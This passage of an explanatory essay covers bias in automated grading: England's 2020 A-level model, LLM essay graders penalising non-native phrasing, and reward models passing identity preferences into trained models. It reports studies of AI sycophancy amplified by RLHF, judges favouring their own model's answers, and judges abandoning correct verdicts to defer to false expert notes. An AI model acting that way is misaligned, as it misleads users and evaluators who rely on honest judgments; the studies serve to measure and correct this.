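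This goes further than shrinkage, because there was no exam score to adjust. Most students could influence their grade only through their place in the ranking and, very slightly, through their GCSE results.

### One strong student at a weak school

Suppose that 60 students at a school took a subject over the previous three years and none got an A or an A*. This year's class of 20 resembles the earlier ones, except that one student's GCSE results are in the top decile nationally, where earlier classes would have had a student in the fifth decile. Her teachers rank her first and predict an A*.

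In Ofqual's example figures, 36.1% of students in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth tenth. If every student's GCSE results are on file, having one top-tenth student in a class of 20 instead of a fifth-tenth student raises the predicted share of A*s by (36.1 − 0.5) / 20, or about 1.8 percentage points. The school's past share was zero, so its predicted share is about 1.8%.

Under the model's rounding rule, the top student in a class of n gets a grade only if the predicted share of students at that grade or better is at least 0.5/n, or half a student. In a class of 20, that is 2.5%. The predicted share of A*s is below that, so she cannot get an A*, however well she would have done in the exam. A different class size would not help, because her effect on the prediction and the share she needs change in the same proportion.

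She gets an A. In the top tenth, 78.6% of students got an A or better, compared with 6.7% in the fifth tenth, so the predicted share is 3.6%. But if the school had GCSE results on file for only 60% of its students, the prediction would fall to about 2.2%, and she would get a B at best.

If the class has a second student just as good, also in place of someone from the fifth tenth, the predicted shares double to 3.6% for an A* and 7.2% for an A or better. The student the teachers rank first now gets an A*. The one ranked second needs a share of 1.5/20, or 7.5%, for an A and narrowly misses it. Unless the national adjustment lifts that student over the boundary, two equally good students get an A* and a B.

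The same rule applied to the lowest grades. If 5% of a school's past students had failed, someone in a similar class of 20 had to fail too, even if the teachers thought everyone would pass. Nationally, teachers predicted a fail in 0.3% of cases for exams that nobody had sat, but the model assigned a fail in 1.8%, or about 11,000 more.

### How accurate the grades were

The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades (about 281,000 of 718,276) and raised 2.2%. Most changes were by one grade, but 3.5% of the teachers' grades fell by two or more.

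Ofqual estimated the model's accuracy by applying it to 2019, when students had taken real exams. For six subjects, the table shows how often the model gave the right grade and how often it came within one grade.

| A-level subject | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| German | 42.1% | 87.0% |
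| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

Once Ofqual left out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject, more than 90% of the model's grades were within one grade of the actual result in 51 of 55 subjects. But a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Ofqual also assumed in this test that teachers had ranked their students correctly. Real rankings contain mistakes, so the model was probably less accurate in 2020 than in the test.

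Ofqual defends the model by noting that ordinary marking is imperfect too. An examiner's marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's about as often as the model got the grade right. But an examiner has read the student's answers, which is necessary for grading students on what they individually deserve.

Teachers' predictions were not very accurate either. In earlier research, about half were exactly right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Grades based on the school's record may well have been correct more often than teachers' predictions in history or biology, but probably less often in Italian. This gives some support to the argument that group information improves accuracy, at least for large subjects in which schools' results are fairly stable.

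The model's results also looked reasonable on average. Nationally, it gave an A or better in 27.6% of cases, 2.4 percentage points more than in 2019. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group. When it tested the method on GCSE English language, the errors in schools' predicted results centered on zero. But averages can come out right even if the model denies a strong student an A*, as long as it gives someone at another school too high a grade.

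### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide when few students take a subject, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured class size as the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of this year's entry and the school's total entry over the earlier years. Students received their teachers' grades if this size was below 5 and the model's prediction if it was above 15. Between those values, the model blended the two. For example, a class of 8 at a school with 24 students in the earlier years counted as 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%.

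Teachers were generous, so students in small classes, who received their teachers' grades unchanged, did better. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes that small, and the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, only 8% of schools did, and the share was half a point above the prediction. The share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 points at private schools but by only 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Smaller classes at private schools probably explain part of that difference.

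Ofqual considered it indefensible to standardize grades statistically for very small classes. But the same problem arises in a class of 20 with one exceptional student, because the school's past results include nobody like her. Statistics can predict roughly how many of the 20 will do well, but that isn't a good reason to limit any one student's grade.

### The withdrawal

The decision to award the teachers' grades instead came on 17 August 2020 (Ofqual, *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020*, 2020). Students kept the model's grade if it was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The final grades therefore reflected the teachers' optimism again, and at least 37.7% of A-level grades were an A or better.

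The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used broadly similar methods. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* (2021) says the models were abandoned because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results. According to the regulator's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models*, the review did not examine individual students' results. Since the exams never took place, nobody can say how many of the 2020 grades were wrong.

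### When a language model infers the background

A language model may be able to infer a student's background from the essay itself. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The tests used 5,592 essays on six topics, from a collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18. Trained people had scored the essays from 1 to 6.

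In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed each writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay. It could answer "uncertain", and did so for gender in 92% of cases. It almost always gave a definite answer on whether the writer was a native speaker, and was correct about 82% of the time.

A program that always answered "native" would have been right more often than GPT-4o, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o beat that rule on only one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. On summer projects, only 26 writers were non-native, yet GPT-4o must have mistaken at least 85 native speakers for non-native ones. A grader that adjusted its marks based on such guesses would often use the wrong group's average.

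Yang and colleagues then found that, across all the writers, GPT-4o's scores were more accurate when it had correctly identified the writer's language background. Its agreement with the human scores was 0.63 when it had done so and 0.49 when it had not, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But among the writers it identified correctly, its average error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the rest, its average error was slightly smaller for non-native speakers.

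A regression analysis found the same pattern. Correct identification was associated with an error 0.16 points lower for native speakers but about 0.34 points higher for non-native speakers. These figures do not show whether GPT-4o graded the non-native writers too harshly or too generously.

If GPT-4o had used first language as Kelley's formula recommends, recognizing non-native writers should have made their scores more accurate. The result is evidence against the idea that a language model that can detect a student's group will use that information well. It does not refute the formula, because GPT-4o may have used the wrong average or given it the wrong weight.

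This pattern also does not show that recognizing the writers caused the errors, because GPT-4o did not have its earlier guess when it scored the essays. The non-native writers it identified correctly probably had more unusual phrasing than those it missed. If GPT-4o scores such phrasing differently from human markers, its errors would be larger for these writers even if it did not use their first language in scoring. The pattern also varied by topic, and it was reversed for essays on mandatory extracurricular activities. Two thirds of the non-native writers had written about distance learning, so that topic strongly influences the overall result.

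Gender made little difference to the scores. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Yancey and others, which found that bias in GPT-4's ratings of short essays did not vary significantly with the writer's gender or first language. These results and the larger errors for some non-native writers come from models that companies have since replaced, so a school using a current model would need to test that model.

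### The same answer in a different style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of phrasing more directly by changing it while keeping the content the same. They wrote correct answers to 20 questions in each of mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer three times, once with grammar mistakes, once in informal language (one solution to an equation ended with "boom x = 4") and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers.

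Two open-weight models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, scored the answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only the content and not to penalize grammar, style or informal language. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average compared with the originals.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
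| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six drops were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was significant, in which Qwen scored mathematics answers 0.40 points lower when they had non-native phrasing. This fits the idea that a judge relies less on superficial features when it can check whether the answer is correct.

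However, the mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models gave nearly perfect scores to most of the answers, and all the original answers were correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models mark answers with mistakes, where a marker has more discretion to give partial credit. It is also hard to rewrite an essay informally without weakening its argument a little. Human markers scored each question only once instead of marking every version, so we don't know whether they would have found the rewritten essays equally good.

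Still, the models penalized non-native phrasing even when explicitly told not to. A student's background can therefore affect a grade without the model estimating how well students from that background usually do. Such a penalty can't be justified as making the grade more accurate when the grade is supposed to measure only content.

Other researchers have told models a student's background directly. Jadhav and colleagues describe an investigation in which nine language models changed the difficulty and framing of their explanations for students with different characteristics, including socioeconomic status and disability. That may be helpful or patronizing, depending on the student, but it doesn't show how background affects grading. In experiments on selecting students, the size and even the direction of the bias differed between versions of a model. In the closest comparison from judging,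 Qwen3 235B strongly preferred stories labeled as written by an educated person, but those stories were not schoolwork.

None of these experiments shows that stating a student's background makes a grade more accurate. To find out, researchers could have a model score the same essays with and without naming each student's real school, then compare both sets of scores with marks from careful human graders who don't know the schools. They would need to report the errors for strong students at weak schools separately, because an improvement in average accuracy could hide them.

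### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers must examine the training data for possible biases, state how accurate the system is, and design it so that a person can oversee it and override its results. An amendment postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

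The Act itself does not forbid a grader from considering a student's school. Where appropriate, providers must report how well the system performs for particular groups, which could reveal larger errors for non-native speakers, like the errors Yang and colleagues found. These reports would be less likely to reveal the kind of error in England's model, which could be accurate on average for a school and still give its best student the wrong grade.

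## How reward models pass identity preferences on to the models they train

A language model learns to write whatever its reward model scores highly, so a mistake in those scores can spread much further than an automated grader's mistake on an essay, which gives one student the wrong mark. Training may also enlarge the mistake, since it responds to differences in score that nobody would notice in a single comparison.

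The experiments on how reward models pass on identity preferences concern race, gender and dialect rather than fame or a school's record. Depending on the experiment, the identity given to the reward model may be that of the person asking the question, the person the question is about, or the writer of the answer. This difference matters because good medical advice can depend on the patient's sex but not on the doctor's.

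### What a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Most reward models learn by the Bradley–Terry method. If r(x, A) is the reward for answer A to prompt x, the predicted chance that people prefer A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Over all the pairs that people have marked, training minimizes the average of

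loss = −log P(better answer over worse answer)

For one pair, the loss is about 0.31 if the better answer leads by a point and 1.31 if it trails by a point.

The formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. If the reward model added 10 points to every answer to that prompt, the loss would stay the same. The data therefore determine how far apart the scores for answers to one prompt should be, but not how they should compare with scores for answers to another prompt. A reward model could score every answer to a woman's question 0.2 points lower than the same answer to a man's, and no training pair would correct it, because each pair compares answers to a single prompt.

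### Identity statements in front of an answer

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, looked for preferences between answers to the same prompt by putting statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" in front of the answers, as if the answerer were speaking. Much of their training data came from advice forums on Reddit, where they treated the comment with more upvotes as the better answer. On the legal-advice forum, a reward model based on Meta's Llama 2 7B agreed with the upvotes 79% of the time.

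The first measure, win-rate deviation, compares two copies of one answer that differ only in the statement. It is the share of comparisons that one statement wins, minus 0.5, so a model with no preference scores zero. For "I am a woman" against "I am a man", the legal-advice model's deviation was 0.40, so it scored the woman's copy higher in about 90% of comparisons. The model also favored personal statements in general, since the copy with "I am a man" beat the copy with no statement in 93% of comparisons.

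The second measure, accuracy deviation, is the change in the model's accuracy when the researchers add statements to a better and a worse answer. It shows whether a statement can outweigh the quality of the advice. When only the worse answer began with "I am a woman", accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, to about 61%. When both answers began with it, accuracy hardly changed.

The models preferred "I am black" to "I am white" in 79% of the legal-advice comparisons. Kumar and colleagues found this preference striking because better-known biases favor men and white people. On a second dataset, of machine-written answers, the models usually preferred no such statement, and tended to prefer "I am white" to "I am black".

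The reversal suggests that the preferences came from the training data. The underlying language models had different preferences before training, but after training on the Reddit data they all favored "woman" and mostly favored "black".

The data may not be the only source, though. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on identical preferences. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama versions favored words like "freedom" and the Gemma versions favored words like "love". The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, whereas each of Kumar and colleagues' forums supplied on the order of 10,000. The study tested preferences about values, so it doesn't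 contradict the finding about identity statements, but it shows that new preference data doesn't always erase what a model learned earlier.

To correct this, Kumar and colleagues added three altered copies of every training pair, with randomly chosen statements in front of the two answers and the original verdict unchanged. A statement then appears about as often on the worse answer as on the better one, so it no longer helps the model predict the verdict. This brought the win-rate deviation between "woman" and "man" close to zero and greatly reduced the accuracy deviations, with little loss of accuracy on the original answers. Training with racial statements also made a model more resistant to gendered ones, though less than training with gendered statements did. The retrained models strongly preferred answers with no statement, which is reasonable for legal advice.

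The remedy doesn't account for questions where the answerer's identity affects which answer is better. If someone asks what it is like to be a woman in the army, for example, personal experience is part of the answer.

These results are weak evidence about current systems. The underlying models date from 2023 or earlier, and people rarely begin legal advice by stating their race. Kumar and colleagues also did not use the reward models to train other models.

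### Dialect as a cue

People's writing can reveal their identity even when they don't state it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used fixed rules to translate 1,843 prompts into the dialect, along with a better and a worse answer to each. All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better answer, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

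Some of these errors would harm the person asking. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" For the dialect version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

The models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals, but awkward translation could be part of the reason. In earlier tests of some of the translation rules, speakers of African American Language rated the results as only moderately natural. When people wrote the pairs, six models significantly favored mainstream English and nine favored African American Language. The evidence that reward models misjudge answers in the dialect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they penalize the dialect itself.

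When the prompt was in African American Language, every reward model preferred an answer in mainstream English. A model trained on such scores would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what those speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

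Choosing a different reward model may not solve such problems. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the preferences of seven older reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same, and prompts asking them to represent a particular group did not correct this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading open models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones, and that a model's benchmark rank does not predict its gender or occupational bias.

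### The same answer under two prompts

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traced an identity preference from a reward model into a model trained with it. The reward model was a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family at or near the top of a standard benchmark, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026).

Here the prompt included the identity of the person asking, as in "I'm a black person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?", or of someone the question was about, such as a ten-year-old boy visiting Disneyland. AI systems prepared 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). In 1,737 of them, the difference should not affect the answer.

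Demir and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt in those 1,737 pairs. They kept the answers with no racial or gendered words and ran a swap test, scoring each one under both versions of its prompt.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt gave the higher reward | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average advantage of the white or male prompt | 0.243 | 0.236 |
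| The same advantage, for answers written to the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| The same advantage, for answers written to the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The last two rows separate two preferences. Averaging the two rows gives a preference of about 0.24 points for white and male prompts, regardless of the answer. Half the difference between the two rows is the extra reward an answer gets under the prompt it was written for, which Demir and colleagues call the own-prompt bonus. It is about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender.

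Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method Demir and colleagues used to train the second model, cancels the constant preference, even though that preference looks like the more serious bias. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, 16 in this experiment. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The model then becomes more likely to write the answers that scored above average.

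To see what this does to each preference, suppose there are two equally good answers. A is typical of what the model writes for a white person, and B of what it writes for a black person. These invented rewards match the averages for race in the table:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| White prompt | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| Black prompt | 1.76 | 1.85 |

Answers under the white prompt score 0.24 points higher on average, but GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so this gap has no effect. Under the white prompt, A scores 0.09 higher than B, and under the black prompt, B scores 0.09 higher than A. The model therefore learns to write A for white people and B for black people, although either answer would serve both groups equally well.

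Dividing by the standard deviation can make this lesson stronger. If A and B were the only answers in the group, a lead of 0.09 points would produce almost the same training signal as a lead of 2. In a real group of 16, the answers differ in other ways too, so the bonus has less influence.

Other uses of the same reward model could reverse which of the two preferences matters more. A developer who kept only conversations whose answers scored above a fixed threshold would be comparing rewards across prompts. Because of the constant preference, the developer would then discard more of the conversations that mention a black person or a woman.

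### Whether a small preference stays small

How much a preference grows depends on how hard training pushes. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this trade-off. If k is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model writes answer y with a probability proportional to

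original probability of y × e^(r(x, y) / k)

If all answers of one kind score d points above all the others, training multiplies the odds that the model writes that kind of answer by e^(d/k). If the model originally writes it half the time and d is 0.09, the share rises to 52% when k is 1, to 71% when k is 0.1 and to more than 99.9% when k is 0.01. A small reward gap can therefore determine nearly all the answers if the penalty is weak. A constant added to every reward under the prompt still makes no difference.

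Demir and colleagues set k to 0.001. The formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough and the model could learn any behavior, so it greatly overstates the effect in practice. GRPO also rescales the rewards, so the 0.09 doesn't apply directly. But the formula shows why the size of a reward model's preference doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect.

The original model's behavior also has to vary. Shapira and colleagues show that training can hardly amplify a behavior the model almost never or almost always shows, because there are few alternatives to choose between.

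The researchers tested the theory on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, reward models on average gave higher rewards to answers that agreed with the mistake than to answers that corrected it. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. When they chose from more answers, the selected answer agreed with the mistake more often on these prompts and less often on the others. A small average preference thus predicted whether selection would increase or reduce sycophancy.

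There is less evidence on the size of the effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces a bias in human ratings through a reward model into the trained model and concludes that its size in real systems has not yet been measured.

Demir and colleagues partly answered this question for identity. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never referred to people. The resulting model treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on pairs of prompts that should get equivalent answers.

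Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful, as measured by its reward on prompts that did not involve people, but it also widened the differences between groups. The resulting model had a larger gap than any of the alternatives in yes-or-no decisions about people who differed only in race or gender. It was also the least accurate on questions that called for equal treatment. Three AI judges rated its open-ended answers lowest on all four criteria: the substance of the advice, the ability it assumed in the person, its tone, and unrequested remarks about identity.

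Another test compared answers written for two groups after swapping words such as "he" and "she", with both sets scored under the same prompt. Before training, the two sets scored almost the same. After ordinary GRPO, the answers originally written for the group in the prompt scored clearly higher, as expected from the own-prompt bonus.

Training began from an unusually neutral model, so these results don't show how much a typical company's model would change. Every run also used the same reward model. Some of the widening may have come from the model learning to use all the details in a prompt, which a reward model without an own-prompt bonus might also have encouraged. A run using a reward model without that bonus would show how much of the widening the bonus caused.

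### Comparing answers under the same prompt

Demir and colleagues tried to stop the widening by making the average reward equal for the two groups, but the Bradley–Terry method does not put rewards under different prompts on a common scale. In the example above, a model that gave both groups the same mixture of A and B would still score 0.24 points higher under the white prompt. To close that gap, training would have to make the answers worse for white people or better for black people, although both groups were already getting the same answers.

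Their main method, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, makes the comparison under one prompt at a time. It takes the model's answers to the male prompt, changes the gendered words so that they refer to a woman, and scores them under the female prompt next to the answers the model actually wrote for a woman. It then does the same in the other direction. If x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ their answers, and τ the word swap, training adds a penalty of

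½ (average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½ (average r(x′, y′) − average r(x′, τ(y)))²

Both rewards inside each bracket come from the same prompt, so the constant preference cancels out. If the two groups get equivalent answers, the penalty is zero. If white people always get answer A and black people always get answer B, each bracket contains a gap of 0.09, and training pushes the model to reduce it.

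The swap follows fixed rules that turn "she" into "he" and "black" into "white" but leave phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged. It cannot change names or subtler signs of identity.

This method received the highest ratings from the AI judges, and its reward on prompts without people was similar to that of ordinary GRPO. Differences between groups still grew, but more slowly. After training, answers written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than answers swapped in from the other group. Before training, the two sets of answers scored almost the same. None of the methods returned the model to its starting point.

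The ratings themselves come from AI judges. On pairs that called for equivalent answers, the three judges' agreement was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because most ratings were near the top of the rating scale. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise in these ratings, but not any bias the judges share.

Standard multiple-choice tests missed much of the problem. A simpler method, which made the model's next-word predictions similar under both prompts, did well on these tests but worse on open-ended answers. One model trained this way told a white person that race had no bearing on saving money. It told a Black person to look to Black-led banks and churches, and claimed that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster than those who don't.

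### When identity belongs in the answer

Because treating everyone identically is sometimes wrong, Demir and colleagues sorted their pairs by whether identity should affect the answer. Cooking instructions should be the same for black and white users, while a request for notable female filmmakers needs different names from a request for male ones. For advice before a blind date, they accepted either the same answer or different ones. They acknowledge that such labels involve contestable moral judgments.

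In a second experiment, they trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the penalty only where identity should not matter. On prompts where identity should matter, the AI judges rated the answers of the model trained with the penalty about as highly as before training, while ratings fell under ordinary GRPO. But the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew just as much with the penalty as without it. On multiple-choice questions that required different treatment, the model trained with the penalty also gave fewer correct answers than the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

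Another approach is to change the reward model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness constraints to the Bradley–Terry loss. One constraint requires the reward model to favor the human-preferred answer with the same average probability in every group. The paper proves that a fairer reward model leads to a fairer trained model, within limits that depend on how far training moves the trained model from its starting point.

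That constraint would not necessarily remove the own-prompt bonus. Suppose raters preferred a warm tone in answers to women and a plain list in answers to men. A reward model that learned both preferences equally well would satisfy the constraint, and the model it trained would still answer women and men differently. The constraint is better suited to problems like the one Mire and colleagues found, where a reward model is less accurate for one group's language.

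### When correcting one bias encourages another

Removing a preference from a reward model can also push training toward a different one. Reward models often favor long answers, so in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted points for length while training a small Llama model with GRPO. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

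A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add length, so a model pushed to be brief can drop them. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher.

Tests of the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can give identical results whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on the answers the newly trained model writes, which may differ from those in the test. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show the correction had worked.

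Lamparth and colleagues did not study identity, but one of Demir and colleagues' alternative methods had a similar side effect. It scored each answer under both versions of the prompt and trained the model on the average. This reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the model began adding unrequested paragraphs about race or gender. Demir and colleagues suspect that these paragraphs scored well under both prompts. Kumar and colleagues' remedy could also have side effects, and finding them would require training a language model with the corrected reward model and reading the language model's answers.

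## Whether the influence of reputation can be removed

The simplest way to remove the influence of reputation cues is to delete them before the judge sees the work. Software can strip out names, affiliations and acknowledgments, give every file the same neutral name, clear its metadata and leave earlier scores out of the prompt. This blinding takes almost no effort and prevents the judge from responding to the deleted cues, but the rest of the work may still reveal who made it.

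### How authors show through

GPT-4o-mini recognized six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues had anonymized, even though the journal published them after the model's training data ended. The researchers rewrote titles and abstracts to prevent this, but a real conference could hardly do the same, because it would then be judging text that the authors hadn't written.

A model may also guess who wrote a paper it has never seen. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave two open-weight models the titles and abstracts of papers released after the models were trained, and asked them to pick the real author from five researchers in the same area. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B put the real author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers who tried the task with five papers each were right only 11% of the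 time, which is worse than guessing, so chance is the better benchmark.

The model's success depends heavily on who the other four candidates are. Gloire and Mitra also looked at the smallest group of candidates that together received half of the model's confidence. This group averaged 1.95 names and included the real author 62% of the time, compared with 39% for a random group of that size. When the other candidates came from a database that finds closer matches, the group grew to 2.78 names and included the author about 51% of the time, compared with 56% for a random group of that size. By this measure, the model could not tell authors from the candidates most like them. An AI judge in normal use also doesn't get a list of five candidates.

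Prose can reveal more about who wrote it than an abstract can. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper says she gave 125 words of her unpublished writing to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. A friend got the same result on his own computer. ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Stevens (2026), a self-described minor internet personality, reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude reliably identified his writing too. But *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, by Mills, quotes Piper as finding that AI could not identify friends of hers who publish little under their own names.

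If AI judges recognize authors in this way, removing names hides the identities of newcomers but not those of well-known writers. Gloire and Mitra, however, found that their models identified junior researchers about as well as senior ones. The models in these tests didn't score the work, so the tests don't show that recognizing an author changes the score.

Some details are hard to remove because they are part of the work or the application. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Models screening the résumés treated applicants from two historically Black colleges differently from applicants from two nearby colleges that were mostly white. In *Implicit Biases in Large Vision–Language Models in Classroom Contexts*, Baldwin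 (2025) told ChatGPT-4o only to rate lecture text inside a picture of a classroom, but the ratings still varied with the race and sex of the teacher in the picture.

Blinding also can't remove a preference for the writing itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked different models' answers to 200 medical questions, and they favored their own model's answers even when they saw no names. This preference was 1.24 ranking positions, and revealing the names reduced it by only 0.09.

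### Telling the judge to ignore the cue

If the cue has to stay in the prompt, a developer can tell the judge to disregard it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested how closely this instruction matches the effect of removing the cue. They wrote 65 scenarios that required a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither.

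The researchers measured the log odds of a model answering "yes" and compared them with its log odds on the blind version. The table shows the average distance between the two, so a model whose answers were unaffected by race and gender would score zero.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
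| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 is enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, while partly reducing the average differences between groups. Some of the added distance comes from a general shift toward "yes" or "no", which changes who gets the loan but isn't discrimination because it affects all groups alike.

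To follow an instruction to ignore reputation, a model has to work out what it would have answered without that information, which requires an accurate estimate of the size and direction of its own bias. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for a famous author but estimates the effect at 0.8. If it subtracts 0.8, the famous author ends up half a point below the blind score. Similarly, in a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 slightly favored men when given no instruction, but favored women by a larger margin when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender.

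Instructions that work in a simple test may also fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks tried four warnings against bias on models making hiring decisions. The models treated groups nearly equally when the prompt was short. But when the researchers added a real company's name, a description of its culture or a rule to interview only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female applicants.

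Other experiments found that warnings help. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked judges to choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one that cited invented studies and institutions. A warning about this kind of false authority raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 79% to 91%, and that of Google's small Gemma 4 model from 51% to 75%. Asking the judge to criticize its own verdict afterwards helped less. Of 106 verdicts that Claude got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the self-criticism corrected 28. The critiques often identified a citation as fake but still described the verdict as unbiased.

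However, in this test the citations always appeared on the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100% without assessing anything else. The gain shows that judges can learn from a single sentence to distrust a cue, but not that they can tell when the cue deserves trust.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured the harm done by such distrust. Their judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI system had completed a task. A note in the prompt said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it, so it was true only when the judge had been wrong.

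The false notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts on a dataset. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work anyway. In at least two thirds of such reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge found the right answer and then deferred to the expert. More reasoning is unlikely to fix this. When a checklist required Claude Sonnet 4.6 to cite evidence for each criterion, the share of correct verdicts it abandoned fell only from 18% to 16%.

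A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews lowered that share to 5%. But it also lowered the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on the earlier reviewer. Let q be the share of disagreements in which that reviewer is right. The warning prevents a harmful change in 13% of the cases where the note is false and a helpful one in 18% of the cases where it is true, so it improves accuracy only if

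0.13 × (1 − q) > 0.18 × q

The warning helps only if the reviewer is right in less than about 42% of disagreements. If the reviewer is right in half of them, the judge does better without the warning. But only about a third of the helpful changes came from better investigation, and many of the others may have been deference that happened to be right.

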